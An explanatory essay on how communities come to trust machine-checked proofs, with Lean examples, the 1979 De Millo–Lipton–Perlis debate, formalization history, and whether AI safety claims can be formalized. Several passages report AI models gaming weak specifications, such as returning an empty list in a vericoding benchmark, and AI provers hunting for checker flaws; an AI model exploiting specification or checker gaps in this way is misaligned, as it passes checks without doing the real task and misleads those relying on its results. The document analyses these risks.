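# How communities come to trust machine-checked proofs, and whether AI safety claims can earn that trust

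## What a machine-checked proof is and what it leaves people to trust

A machine-checked proof is an argument that a computer program has verified step by step. Mathematicians use such proofs to prove theorems. Engineers use them to show that software or a chip design behaves as intended on every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. AI systems now write a large and growing share of these proofs, and some researchers hope that the same method could support claims about the safety of AI systems. Whether that is possible depends on what a machine-checked proof establishes and how much people must still take on trust.

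An ordinary mathematical proof is written in prose and leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A *formal proof* spells out every step in a fixed logical language, and each step follows by a stated rule. Writing one by hand is very tedious, so people use a *proof assistant*, a program in which people or AI systems write formal proofs and have them checked. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. *Formalization* is the translation of a statement or proof from ordinary mathematical language into a formal one.

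### Four lines of Lean

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, slightly adapted from the tutorial site Learn X in Y Minutes. It proves that zero is even.

```lean
def Even (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2*k

theorem zero_even : Even 0 :=
  have h : 2 * 0 = 0 := Nat.mul_zero 2
  Exists.intro 0 h.symm
```

The first line only defines what "even" means. `Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `∃` means "there exists", so a number n is even when n = 2k for some k. The next line names the theorem and, after the colon, states that 0 is even. Everything after `:=` is the proof.

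To prove that something exists, it is enough to give an example, and here k = 0 works. The line beginning with `have` proves that 2 × 0 = 0 and labels this equation `h`. It uses `Nat.mul_zero`, an earlier theorem that any number times zero is zero, with 2 as the number. The last line completes the proof by supplying 0 and `h.symm`, which is the same equation reversed to read 0 = 2 × 0. If the last line supplied 1 instead of 0, the proof would fail, because Lean would require a proof that 0 = 2 × 1 and `h.symm` does not prove that.

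The *kernel* is the part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs. Developers keep it small so that others can inspect it, and no other part of the software needs the same trust. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. The kernel also rejects an invalid proof written by an AI model.

The proof of `Nat.mul_zero` rests on earlier definitions and theorems, and this chain has to end somewhere. An *axiom* is a statement the system accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and users can add more. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that false or contradictory axioms undermine every proof built on them. A single command lists the axioms behind any theorem and reveals gaps where an author wrote the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof. The theorem about zero depends on no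 axioms.

Most proofs also draw on a *library*, a stock of definitions and theorems that others have already formalized. Lean's main library, Mathlib, had more than 500 contributors and 1.8 million lines of code at the time of *Verified Collaboration*, a talk by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2025). *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) argues that a library doesn't itself need to be trusted, because every item in it comes with a checked proof. That is right about the proofs but slightly overstated for the definitions. Suppose the definition of `Even` had 3 where 2 belongs. With the matching change in its proof, `zero_even` would still pass under the same name, and Lean would also accept a proof that 9 is even. So The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes its everyday check conditional on the user trusting that the library's authors made sure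 their theorems express the intended meanings.

An error is easy to see in a four-line file, but some machine-checked projects are too large for people to review. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes a release of 1,945,081 lines and calls line-by-line human inspection neither realistic nor meaningful as a test of acceptance. Its authors leave the proof steps to the kernel and take responsibility for the definitions and the wording of the target theorem. The Equational Theories Project, an online collaboration in algebra, settled 22,028,942 questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Equational Theories Project* that human moderators could not have reviewed contributions on that scale, so Lean checked them.

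### A sorting program that returns nothing

A *specification* is a formal statement of what a program or system is supposed to do. *Formal verification* means proving that a program, a design or a model of a system meets its specification.

Take a program that should sort a list of numbers. An obvious specification is that the output must be in increasing order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, use this case to show how a proof can succeed and be worthless. In Lean the specification might look like this, with a proof underneath that a certain program meets it:

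```lean
def OrderedOutput (program : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ input, List.Sorted (· ≤ ·) (program input)

theorem passes : OrderedOutput (fun _ => []) :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The definition requires the program to return an ordered list for every input list. The program in the theorem, `fun _ => []`, ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two items out of order, so the program meets the specification and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

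The specification lacks any link between what goes in and what comes out. A Lean course page, *Specifications in Practice*, supplies it as a second condition, joined here to the first by `∧`, which means "and":

```lean
def CorrectSort (program : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  OrderedOutput program ∧ ∀ input, program input ~ input
```

The symbol `~` means that one list is a permutation of the other, with the same items each appearing the same number of times. Given [3, 1, 2], the do-nothing program returns the empty list, which is not a permutation of those three numbers, so no proof that the program meets `CorrectSort` can exist. A real sorting method still meets the specification, but its proof has grown from one line to four supporting theorems because the specification is now harder to meet.

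The permutation condition alone would also be too weak, since a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. The course page's English text wrongly claims that a program returning the empty list would satisfy the permutation condition. The Lean definition next to that sentence is correct, but Lean does not check the English text.

AI systems already find such gaps. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models specifications and had them write both the program and the proof. One task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification required that a number be in the result exactly when it is in the input and appears once in the result. A model answered with the empty list, which satisfies this condition because no number is in an empty list and no number appears once in it. The specification was presumably meant to require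 separately that the result contain the same numbers as the input and that none appear twice. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful solutions, they judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations from another source.

Fixing one gap in a specification doesn't guarantee that there are no others. `CorrectSort`, for instance, doesn't limit running time, so a program that takes a century to sort ten numbers satisfies it. The *Insertion Sort* chapter of the textbook *Software Foundations* quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." The chapter says nobody can prove they have the right specification, because the requirement starts as an informal idea in someone's head.

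### Four questions behind every proof

Any claim that rests on a machine-checked proof raises four questions:

1. Is the derivation valid?
2. Does the formal statement express what its authors meant?
3. Does the formal model match the world?
4. Do the people who must rely on the claim have reason to accept it?

A proof assistant checks whether a derivation is valid, and it does so extremely well, though its kernel is a program and can have bugs. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements." The strictest checking that The Lean Language Reference recommends uses several separately written kernels, and even then the reference lists the absence of human error in the theorem statement among the remaining assumptions.

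A well-known case from September 2026 shows that checking a derivation does not settle what the theorem means. OpenAI announced that about ten thousand AI agents had proved, in 88 hours, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Formalizing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. Human reviewers still had to compare the Lean statement with the mathematical claim, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reported later that month that their review was incomplete. The paper also points out that most people who speak of "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the version without an outside force. Someone who hears only that Navier–Stokes has a machine-checked proof may well misunderstand which theorem was proved.

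Whether a statement matches the world is a separate question, because it can express exactly what its writers meant and still describe an idealized machine. In `CorrectSort`, numbers can be arbitrarily large. A processor stores numbers in a fixed number of bits, and one that grows too large can wrap around to a wrong value. Some verification tools make the programmer deal with this overflow and others don't. Bursuc and colleagues found that models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose numbers have no size limit, and on 44% in Verus, which verifies programs that use the machine's own numbers. They think the need to handle overflow is probably one of the reasons for the gap. A proof in either language also establishes nothing about the compiler, the chip or any sensors that feed the program, unless somebody has modelled them too.

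### Relying on a proof one cannot check

Even if the derivation is valid, the statement is the intended one and the model fits, a government minister or a hospital patient can't see that this is so. The proof can be correct without that person being justified in relying on it.

The philosopher John Hardwig analyzed such reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), long before it became a question about software. He considers a layperson B and an expert A. B has not done the inquiry behind A's belief, may be unable to do it, and may not understand the evidence even if A explains it. Hardwig argues that B can still believe rationally when B *has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons*. These are reasons to think that A is competent and has done the necessary work. Thinking everything through for oneself would leave people with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

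Experts are in this position too. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was reached. He concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows it.

Correctness and justification can come apart in both directions. Someone who believes a correct proof because a stranger online posted a screenshot of a green tick has no good reason for the belief. Someone who relies on a careful and well-regarded team may be justified even if the team has made a mistake, and Hardwig grants as much. He also allows the layperson to refuse. If the expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is covering for colleagues, declining to defer can be rational. Hardwig adds that such suspicions matter more to outsiders than to fellow experts, who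 can test the argument itself. (Some philosophers dispute part of this. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects Hardwig's view that B has no evidence for the claim itself, but keeps the dependence on experts.)

Proof assistants seem to offer a way out of this dependence. De Moura tells his audience that they can use his proofs without trusting him, because they can export a proof and run someone else's checker on it, or write their own. Mathematicians have tended to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, but they can build on formalized results from anywhere.

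Machine checking helps the minister much less. She could run the checker, or have an aide do it, and learn that the kernel accepts a proof of a statement she can't read. She still depends on experts to tell her whether the statement means what the press release claims and whether the model fits the actual system. If those experts work for the company whose product is in question, Hardwig's reasons for refusing to defer to experts fully apply. The checker would catch an invalid derivation from a biased author, but it can't detect bias in the choice of what to prove.

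### What counts as an AI safety claim

An *AI safety claim* is a statement that an AI system, or something built around it, will not cause a named harm under stated conditions. Some of these claims are as easy to formalize as the claim that a program sorts a list correctly, but others may be impossible to formalize.

An easy case is a small neural network whose output must stay within bounds, say because it sets the angle of a valve. The smallest such network is a single unit that computes max(0, 2x − 1) for an input x between 0 and 1. The quantity 2x − 1 then lies between −1 and 1, and replacing negative values with 0 leaves an output between 0 and 1. This argument is a proof that a kernel could check. Larger networks chain many such units together. Each unit is either at zero or active, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The work of proving the bounds can become enormous, but the statement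 to be proved stays short and exact. People still have to judge whether the computer's rounding respects the bounds and whether a valve within those bounds is safe.

A harder claim is that the software around a model cannot leak a secret key, such as the credential that opens a company's servers. The proof has to hold whatever text the model produces, so the analysis can ignore the model almost entirely. But someone must define "leak". A standard approach in computer security compares two runs that are identical except for the key. If an outsider observes the same thing in both runs, for every pair of keys, the observations reveal nothing about the key. However, software usually has to use its key, for example to sign a message, and then the outputs should differ. The definition therefore needs exceptions, and a careless one can leave a gap like the one the empty list exposed in the sorting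 example. The definition must also list what an outsider can observe. If it omits response time, the proof doesn't cover leaks through timing.

The claim people care about most is that a model will not help cause a catastrophe. A formal version would say that, for every conversation, the model's output does not help bring about a catastrophe, but "help" is hard to define. The same paragraph of chemistry may be useless to one reader and the last thing another needs, depending on what they already know and what they do next, and no one has a formal definition that captures this. A developer could instead prove something definable, such as that a particular filter never flags the output. But a model that does harm in ways the filter misses would satisfy that claim, and so would a model that never answers anything, as in the earlier example of the empty list.

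## The argument that proofs are believed because people read them

In May 1979 the American computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal proofs about programs would never earn anyone's trust, because nobody would read them. (Alan Perlis is quoted earlier on the gap between the informal and the formal.) They said a theorem becomes believable when other mathematicians read its proof, retell it, teach it and use it. The verification of a large program goes through none of this, so they predicted that program verification was "bound to fail".

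That conclusion follows only if reading by a community is the only good way to come to believe a proof. The authors mostly assert this rather than argue for it, saying that people either believe an unread verification blindly or don't believe it at all. Much of the dispute since then has been about whether a machine check is another good way.

### How a theorem earns belief

On the 1979 account, a proof starts as a message. The mathematician runs into the hall to find a listener, then circulates a draft, then submits it to referees. Readers who find the proof convincing put it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in their own proofs, and each success adds to confidence in it. In an earlier version, presented at a 1977 conference, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis admit that very few theorems pass through all these filters. With an estimated 200,000 new theorems a year, people read the ones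 that look interesting, so simple and attractive theorems get the most scrutiny.

*Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of letters the journal printed that November, shows that many readers were delighted, but Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, was not. He wrote that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that he didn't believe in having its correctness "decided by a general election". He compared programmers who merely ran test cases to geometers before Euclid, who could only try a theorem out on some diagrams. He wanted the journal's publisher to make programmers convince readers as mathematicians do, which De Millo and colleagues had also recommended, but he didn't ask for formal proofs.

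The 1979 argument is about how people come to believe theorems. Lamport is right that a vote can't make a false theorem true, but a community still has to decide which theorems to rely on.

One story that De Millo and colleagues tell weakens their own argument. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and each group had every reason to find a mistake in the other's, but neither could. Eventually a third group got a result that agreed with the Americans. De Millo and colleagues tell this story to show that a proof doesn't settle a question by itself. It also shows that highly motivated experts can read a wrong proof and miss the error. The case depended on long symbolic and numerical calculations, which computers are good at checking.

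### How closely mathematicians read

The 1979 paper based its account of mathematical practice on experience, and decades passed before anyone studied refereeing systematically. By far the largest study, *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen 2024), draws on 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, and more than 100 referee reports and related letters. A paper often has only one referee, who typically checks the key places where such an argument could fail and anything that looks suspicious, rather than every line. The author's reputation also matters. Referees rarely find a plain mistake. More often they get stuck at a gap, which the author then tries to fill. One referee said the process "adds a bit of certainty". Most of the journals discussed in the interviews were highly ranked, so checking may well be less thorough elsewhere.

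Smaller studies support this. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) surveyed 13 editors and found that only about half expected referees to check every detail of a proof. Greiffenhagen also summarizes a survey of 54 mathematicians and a study based on seven interviews. In the survey, some mathematicians said they checked everything, while others trusted certain authors. In the interviews, referees usually checked in detail only what looked surprising. Geist and colleagues quote a mathematician as saying that a referee with little time tends to believe a 50-page paper by a famous author, reasoning that the author is the one publishing it.

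Ordinary readers take shortcuts as well. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine research mathematicians for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* and found that one of their strategies was to appeal to the authority of others who had read the proof. A follow-up survey of 118 mathematicians at top American departments (Mejía-Ramos and Weber 2014) largely agreed with the interviews, and 92% said that they often skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas first. But when Inglis and Alcock (2018) recorded experts' eye movements over whole research papers for *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, they found no evidence of skimming. Mathematicians may not describe their own reading reliably, which is a reason for some caution about the interview studies too.

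The social process is real, but much of it consists of relying on what other people have read, which is the dependence on experts that Hardwig described. The mathematician Thomas Hales, whom Geist and colleagues quote, wondered how he could become confident enough to cite a fundamental theorem whose proof filled a 1,728-page preprint. He thought he would be lucky to work through it in a year.

Many mathematicians want to hear that several experts have checked a proof before they build on it without checking it themselves. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) defends this practice, arguing that experts validate a proof in different ways, so each additional one makes a surviving error less likely. Even extensive checking can fail to settle whether a proof is correct. By one estimate, mathematicians have spent more than 30 researcher-years checking Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof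 of the abc conjecture, a statement in number theory. *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?* describes the result as a theorem in Japan and still a conjecture in Germany, where Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix believe they have found a flaw.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) is right that confidence in a proof comes from a community, but it overestimates how much that community reads. It therefore overstates the difference between unread verifications and ordinary theorems.

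### Long proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues argue that verifications are so long and dull that nobody will discuss them informally, and so nobody will refine them. Verifying even a tiny program can take dozens of pages. They imagine a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and returns hours later to a 20,000-line verification. They also cite an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would fill about two thousand pages.

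W. D. Maurer, a verification researcher at George Washington University, answered with a letter of 17 numbered points. He compared a verifier to a compiler, the program that translates readable code into machine instructions. People had resisted compilers for much the same reasons, he argued, but by 1979 they trusted a compiler's output without reading it. Maurer also considered *Principia Mathematica*, the three volumes in which Whitehead and Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic, and which De Millo and colleagues called the deathblow for the formalist view. He calculated that a computer running a million instructions a second could check all 1,907 pages in under two hours, assuming 35 lines a page and 100,000 machine instructions a line.

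Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) revisited the argument in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, when they could point to working proof assistants. They think the two-thousand-page estimate rests on a misunderstanding. A formal proof can use theorems that a machine has already checked instead of starting from first principles, as the Lean proof that zero is even did with `Nat.mul_zero`.

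They explain this through the *Curry–Howard correspondence*, the basis of several proof assistants. A statement corresponds to a type, which is a programming language's label for a kind of expression, and a proof corresponds to a program of that type. In the Lean example, `Even 0` was the type and everything after `:=` was the program. Checking the proof therefore means type-checking the program, which never requires running it or expanding its lemmas. De Millo and colleagues had proposed nearly the same analogy, with specifications as theorems and programs as proofs, apparently without knowing that logicians already had it.

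The 1979 paper's more mathematical argument about length is that a computer able to decide the truth of every formula up to a thousand bits long, even in a simple theory, would have to fill the observable universe. Maurer replied that this concerns all formulas at once. People can prove that particular programs halt, even though no program can decide this for every program.

He even disputed the claim that nobody runs down the hall with a verification. A colleague couldn't see why a certain short sorting program always finishes. It walks along a list of 100 numbers comparing neighbours. If two neighbours are in order it steps forward, and if not it swaps them and steps back, so its position I wanders up and down. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he saw the answer, and he rushed back. Let U be the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order, and watch the quantity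 2U − I + 99:

- A step forward without a swap raises I by 1, so the quantity falls by 1.
- A swap lowers U by 1, and the step back lowers I by 1, so the quantity changes by −2 + 1 = −1.
- A swap at the very start of the list sends the program forward instead, and the quantity falls by 3.

While the program runs, I is at most 99 and U is at least 0, so the quantity is never negative. A whole number that keeps falling but never goes below zero can fall only a finite number of times, so the program stops.

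De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that Maurer could mull over the proof because the program was short and clean. They doubted that he would do the same for a report writer in an accounting package. Their reply seems fair, since the idea behind the proof was what excited Maurer, and he agreed that nobody can really read the fully formal text. Formal proofs are still long and dull, as the 1.9 million lines of the Hamilton project show, but it doesn't follow that people can't trust them.

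### Specifications as messy as the programs

The complaint about specifications has held up much better. De Millo and colleagues point out that the French national railway's payroll used more than 3,000 pay rates, that the specifications of an operating system fill volumes, and that real requirements can change daily. Someone also has to turn an informal requirement into a formal one, and no proof covers that step.

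Maurer accepted this. He wrote that a proof shows that a program meets its specification, but that there is no way to prove what users want, and that in practice specification bugs usually outnumber program bugs. He expected verified programs to make mistakes such as sending out checks for $0.00, because their specifications didn't rule them out. Another correspondent, Richard Hill, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organizations that spent 48% of their staff hours on maintenance and enhancement. Emergency fixes and routine debugging took only 17% of that time, or about 8% of all staff hours. Proofs could have saved some of that 8%, but much of the rest of the maintenance and enhancement time went on changes that users asked for.

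Joshua Turner, of an insurance company, went further and argued that a machine-readable specification is itself a program, roughly as long as the one under test and just as likely to contain mistakes. His argument holds for payroll but not for sorting, because `CorrectSort` needed only two short conditions, and the same specification would work for any sorting method, however complicated. Proof is therefore most useful when the requirement is much simpler than the program that meets it.

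Lipton has kept returning to the point. In *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019), he admits to mixed feelings about the old paper but asks again, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" In *Discussion About Proving—Again* (2022), he reduces the argument to the claims that the correctness of real systems is terribly complex and that the proof methods of mathematics don't suit huge, complex statements. He then wonders whether there should be some middle ground.

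The 1979 paper also warns of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a system can't fail remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had made no special provision for run-time errors, because verified programs weren't supposed to have any. Maurer answered that a verifier lists every assumption the proof depends on as well as printing "VERIFIED", but the list helps only if someone reads it.

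### From toy programs to real systems

De Millo and colleagues did not object to proofs about small algorithms, but they denied that such proofs would ever combine into a proof about a working system. Because changing one line can break a large program, they saw no reason to think that a large verification could be the sum of many small ones, or that a proof would still hold after such a change. They noted that nobody had verified a business system that printed real checks.

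Maurer called this one of the paper's most important fallacies. If a program consists of a main part and n subroutines, one can prove each subroutine correct against its own specification and then prove the main part using only those specifications, for a total of n + 1 proofs. After a careful change to one subroutine, the proofs of the unmodified ones remain valid. Maurer made an exception for some awkward ways of passing data between subroutines. He offered to verify a two-page check-writing program for about $10,000, which he agreed was not cost-effective.

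Events have gone Maurer's way. By 2009 Asperti and colleagues could point to verified compilers, hardware components and parts of operating systems. They also gave reasons for modesty. The largest formal proofs in mathematics that they mention ran to 75,000 lines, which is negligible beside a modern operating system, and formalizing one textbook page took about a week. (OpenAI's agents needed 17 hours for the whole Navier–Stokes proof in 2026.)

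In their 1979 response, De Millo and colleagues complained that there was "absolutely no objective evidence" that verification worked as well as ordinary testing. A reader commenting on Lipton's 2019 post gave some. A tool called Csmith tested C compilers by generating random programs and checking whether they were translated correctly. It found bugs in every compiler its makers tried, but none in the verified middle part of a compiler called CompCert, after about six years of processor time. The premise that verification can't get beyond toy programs has failed. A weaker version survives, because code like payroll software, which is full of special cases and changes constantly, is still a poor candidate for proof.

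### Two ideals of proof

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote a history of this quarrel, *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), and found two ideals of proof coexisting. One, sustained by mathematics, is rigorous argument that convinces competent mathematicians. The other, sustained by logic and computer science, is formal derivation, in which every step follows by a rule that a machine can apply. Neither side is simply mistaken about what "proof" means. Greiffenhagen cites MacKenzie's related work on the four-colour theorem, where a proof that depended on a computer led to a dispute over what counts as a proof.

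Asperti and colleagues think the ideals are compatible. Proofs have always had two purposes, to certify that a statement is true and to explain why. A computer could take over the certifying while people look for explanations.

Lipton values proofs almost entirely for what they explain. Gauss gave the first proof of a law called quadratic reciprocity and then published six more, and there are now over two hundred, which would be pointless if a proof only checked that a theorem was true. This is a good argument that mathematicians want more than certification, but it doesn't show that certification is worthless. Lipton also doubts that a formal proof would end the abc dispute, but that dispute seems to count against his view. Years of attempted explanation failed to bring the two sides to agreement, whereas a formal proof of a correctly stated theorem would at least settle whether the contested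 step can be made to work.

De Millo and Lipton have not abandoned their argument. In June 2021 they defended their paper at an online event billed as a debate, but *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) notes that "debate" was the wrong word because both speakers and the moderator agreed.

### The 2026 restatement

In November 2026 the two surviving authors returned to the subject, after OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, 162 of them with Lean proofs. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the 1979 argument to mathematics itself. They say that producing proofs now takes almost no effort, while human attention is as scarce as ever. They raise three objections, which they call specification, regress and utility.

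An AI system may formalize a conjecture wrongly and then prove a trivial version of it. DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the danger with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a cube-shaped cavity has twice as many of each, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had no definition that excluded such cases, and mathematicians needed about another century to find one.

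The objection is sound, and the do-nothing sorting program is a small example of it. However, Euler's proof was written by a human and read by people for generations. In a proof assistant, he would have had to define "solid" before he could start, and if his definition had included the hollow cube, he could not have completed the proof. A definition that was too narrow would have passed, so someone still has to read the definitions, though that is far less reading than the whole proof. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, which is hard to reconcile with their complaint about a flood of verified theorems.

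If a program checks the proof, something has to check the program, which starts a regress. DeMillo and Lipton say a mathematician must trust the language model that found the argument, the translation of that argument into Lean, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath. The model doesn't need to be trusted, because the kernel applies the same checks to a proof whoever wrote it. But the kernel and the software beneath it do, and the bugs that people found in Lean in 2026 show that this is a practical worry.

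The best reply is that human checking also has a regress, since nobody checks the referee, and that people can run a formal proof through separately written checkers. But one of DeMillo and Lipton's points is stronger now than in 1979. In formal logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable, and an AI system searching for whatever the checker will accept is more likely to come across a flaw than a mathematician trying to understand the problem.

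DeMillo and Lipton ask what use an unreadable proof would be even if the statement were right and the checker flawless, since it teaches no technique and gives a graduate student nothing to build on. They challenge AI companies to pick one result, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone to explain it and take questions from the floor. This would be a good test of whether anyone understands the result but a poor test of its correctness, and they say themselves that acceptance for presentation certifies nothing.

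The objection is strong for mathematics but much weaker for programs, which were the subject in 1979. A patient on an infusion pump needs the software to give the right dose, and doesn't benefit from an illuminating proof. The 1979 paper itself observes that engineers use theorems by plugging numbers into them. DeMillo and Lipton later list Lean verification, alongside examination by other people, among "different grounds for rational inference", whereas the 1979 argument depended on reading being the only such ground.

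## How proof assistants won acceptance in mathematics

In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected that nobody would believe a proof that people couldn't read. Mathematicians already had a test case, because Appel and Haken had proved the four color theorem in 1976 with a computation far too long to check by hand. Referees received more such proofs over the next decades, and proof assistants won much of their acceptance by checking them.

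### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. People had conjectured this since the 1850s, and in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof by contradiction. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Appel and Haken listed 1,834 arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that it can't contain any, because one could then turn a four-colouring of a smaller map into a four-colouring of the whole.

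Both claims about the list needed a computer. *What is the point of computers?* (Buzzard, 2022) puts the computer's share of the work at a billion cases, and *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (Hales, 2013) reports that they took about 1,200 hours on an IBM mainframe. A referee could follow the plan of the proof but not the cases, and mathematicians in 1976 had little experience checking other people's programs.

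The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it works. Nobody could survey the proof of the four-color theorem. Tymoczko didn't doubt the theorem, but he thought people believed it partly on the evidence of a machine's output, much as physicists trust an instrument. He concluded that accepting the proof brought an element of experiment into mathematics.

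He was right that nobody could survey the proof, but his standard is stricter than ordinary practice, since referees often approve papers without going through every line. The more practical worry was that Appel and Haken's program might contain a bug.

Georges Gonthier removed most of that worry in 2004 with a 60,000-line formal proof in Rocq. He worked from a variant of the argument that four other mathematicians had published in 1997. His proof covers both the computation and the ordinary mathematics around it, such as the step from maps drawn on a plane to a finite problem about graphs. He also simplified the topology.

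Gonthier's proof also relies on a computer, but Buzzard argues that few people had ever read or used Appel and Haken's program, whereas Rocq has a small kernel and many users. A bug in Rocq that let false theorems through would probably have been found in some other project. Tymoczko's objection still applies, because nobody can survey Gonthier's formal proof either, but people now have much better reasons to trust the machine.

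Other computer proofs had no such check. In 1989 Clement Lam showed by computer that no finite projective plane of order 10 exists. Such a plane would have 111 points and 111 lines, with any two lines meeting in exactly one point. The search took about 2,000 hours on a Cray supercomputer. Lam was unwilling to call the result a proof, because programming mistakes are so easy to make, and he asked for independent verification. Hales wrote in 2013 that nobody had provided any.

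### The Kepler conjecture

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, which had been open for more than 350 years. The conjecture is that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a pyramid of cannonballs, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. Their proof used a computer to check more than 23,000 inequalities, and the calculations originally took about 2,000 hours.

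The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most respected journals in the field, gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005 anyway.

Mathematicians build on each other's results, so small doubts about individual theorems add up. A theory that needs 50 independent results, each 99% certain, has only about a 60% chance of resting on no mistakes.

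Hales announced in 2003 that he would produce a formal proof in a project called Flyspeck. The project used HOL Light and Isabelle, took around 12 years, and ended with 22 authors and over half a million lines of code. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the labour at about 20 work-years. Hales also won converts to formal proof through the project. Buzzard, who later became one of Lean's best-known advocates, describes a 2017 talk by Hales about Flyspeck as his turning point.

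### A theorem that nobody doubted

A *group* is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing two in a row always gives a transformation in the collection, and each one can be undone. In 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, a result called the odd order theorem. A solvable group breaks down into very simple groups that behave like the hours on a clock. A complete version of the proof fills two books, not counting the basics of group theory.

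The odd order theorem had already passed refereeing when Gonthier led a team of 15 that spent six years formalizing in Rocq the two books containing its proof. Each line of text became five lines of code on average. Buzzard thinks the project showed mathematicians that a proof assistant could handle whole books of research mathematics without slowing to a stop. He thinks it taught them nothing about whether the theorem was true, since Thompson would not have received the Fields Medal in 1970 if anyone had doubted it.

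### Why Scholze asked for a formal proof

Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, asked for a formal proof of one of his own theorems because he suspected nobody else was reading the proof. He and Dustin Clausen had been developing *condensed mathematics*, which replaces the topological spaces used across geometry and analysis with objects that are easier to handle algebraically. Scholze thought the whole theory depended on this theorem, whose proof was very technical.

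At the end of 2020 Scholze asked Buzzard whether a study group at Imperial College London had gone through this proof in detail. It hadn't, and other mathematicians had told Scholze the same. He thought it possible that only he and Clausen had ever read the proof carefully, and that this might still be true after refereeing. This is a more worrying failure than in the Kepler case, because the *Annals* referees knew what they had been unable to check.

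Scholze published a challenge to users of proof assistants, which became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Only the Lean community seems to have responded. Johan Commelin, an arithmetic geometer, led a team that grew to more than ten people. Within six months, they had formalized the unwieldy intermediate result on which the main theorem depends. This relieved most of Scholze's concern about correctness. The team finished formalizing the main theorem in July 2022.

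The work also improved the mathematics. Scholze told Buzzard that it had helped him understand what makes the proof work. Commelin simplified the argument in several places and removed its dependence on earlier work by Breen and Deligne.

### Why the tools stayed marginal for decades

The first proof assistants date from the 1960s. For a long time they demanded a lot of work in return for very little mathematics. Buzzard's example is this identity:

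(x + y)(x + 2y)(x + 3y) = x³ + 6x²y + 11xy² + 6y³

A student checks a simple algebraic identity by multiplying out the brackets and collecting terms. A proof from the axioms of arithmetic has to justify every regrouping and reordering of those terms, which could take about 30 lines in the early systems. Later systems have *tactics*, small programs that combine such steps automatically, and Lean's `ring` tactic can prove the identity in one line.

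Missing libraries of formalized mathematics were another obstacle. In 2004 Jeremy Avigad and three colleagues used Isabelle to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. They chose a proof that avoids complex analysis because Isabelle's library didn't cover it yet. Others formalized the theorem in HOL Light in 2009 and in Metamath in 2016, partly because translating a proof from one system to another was extremely difficult.

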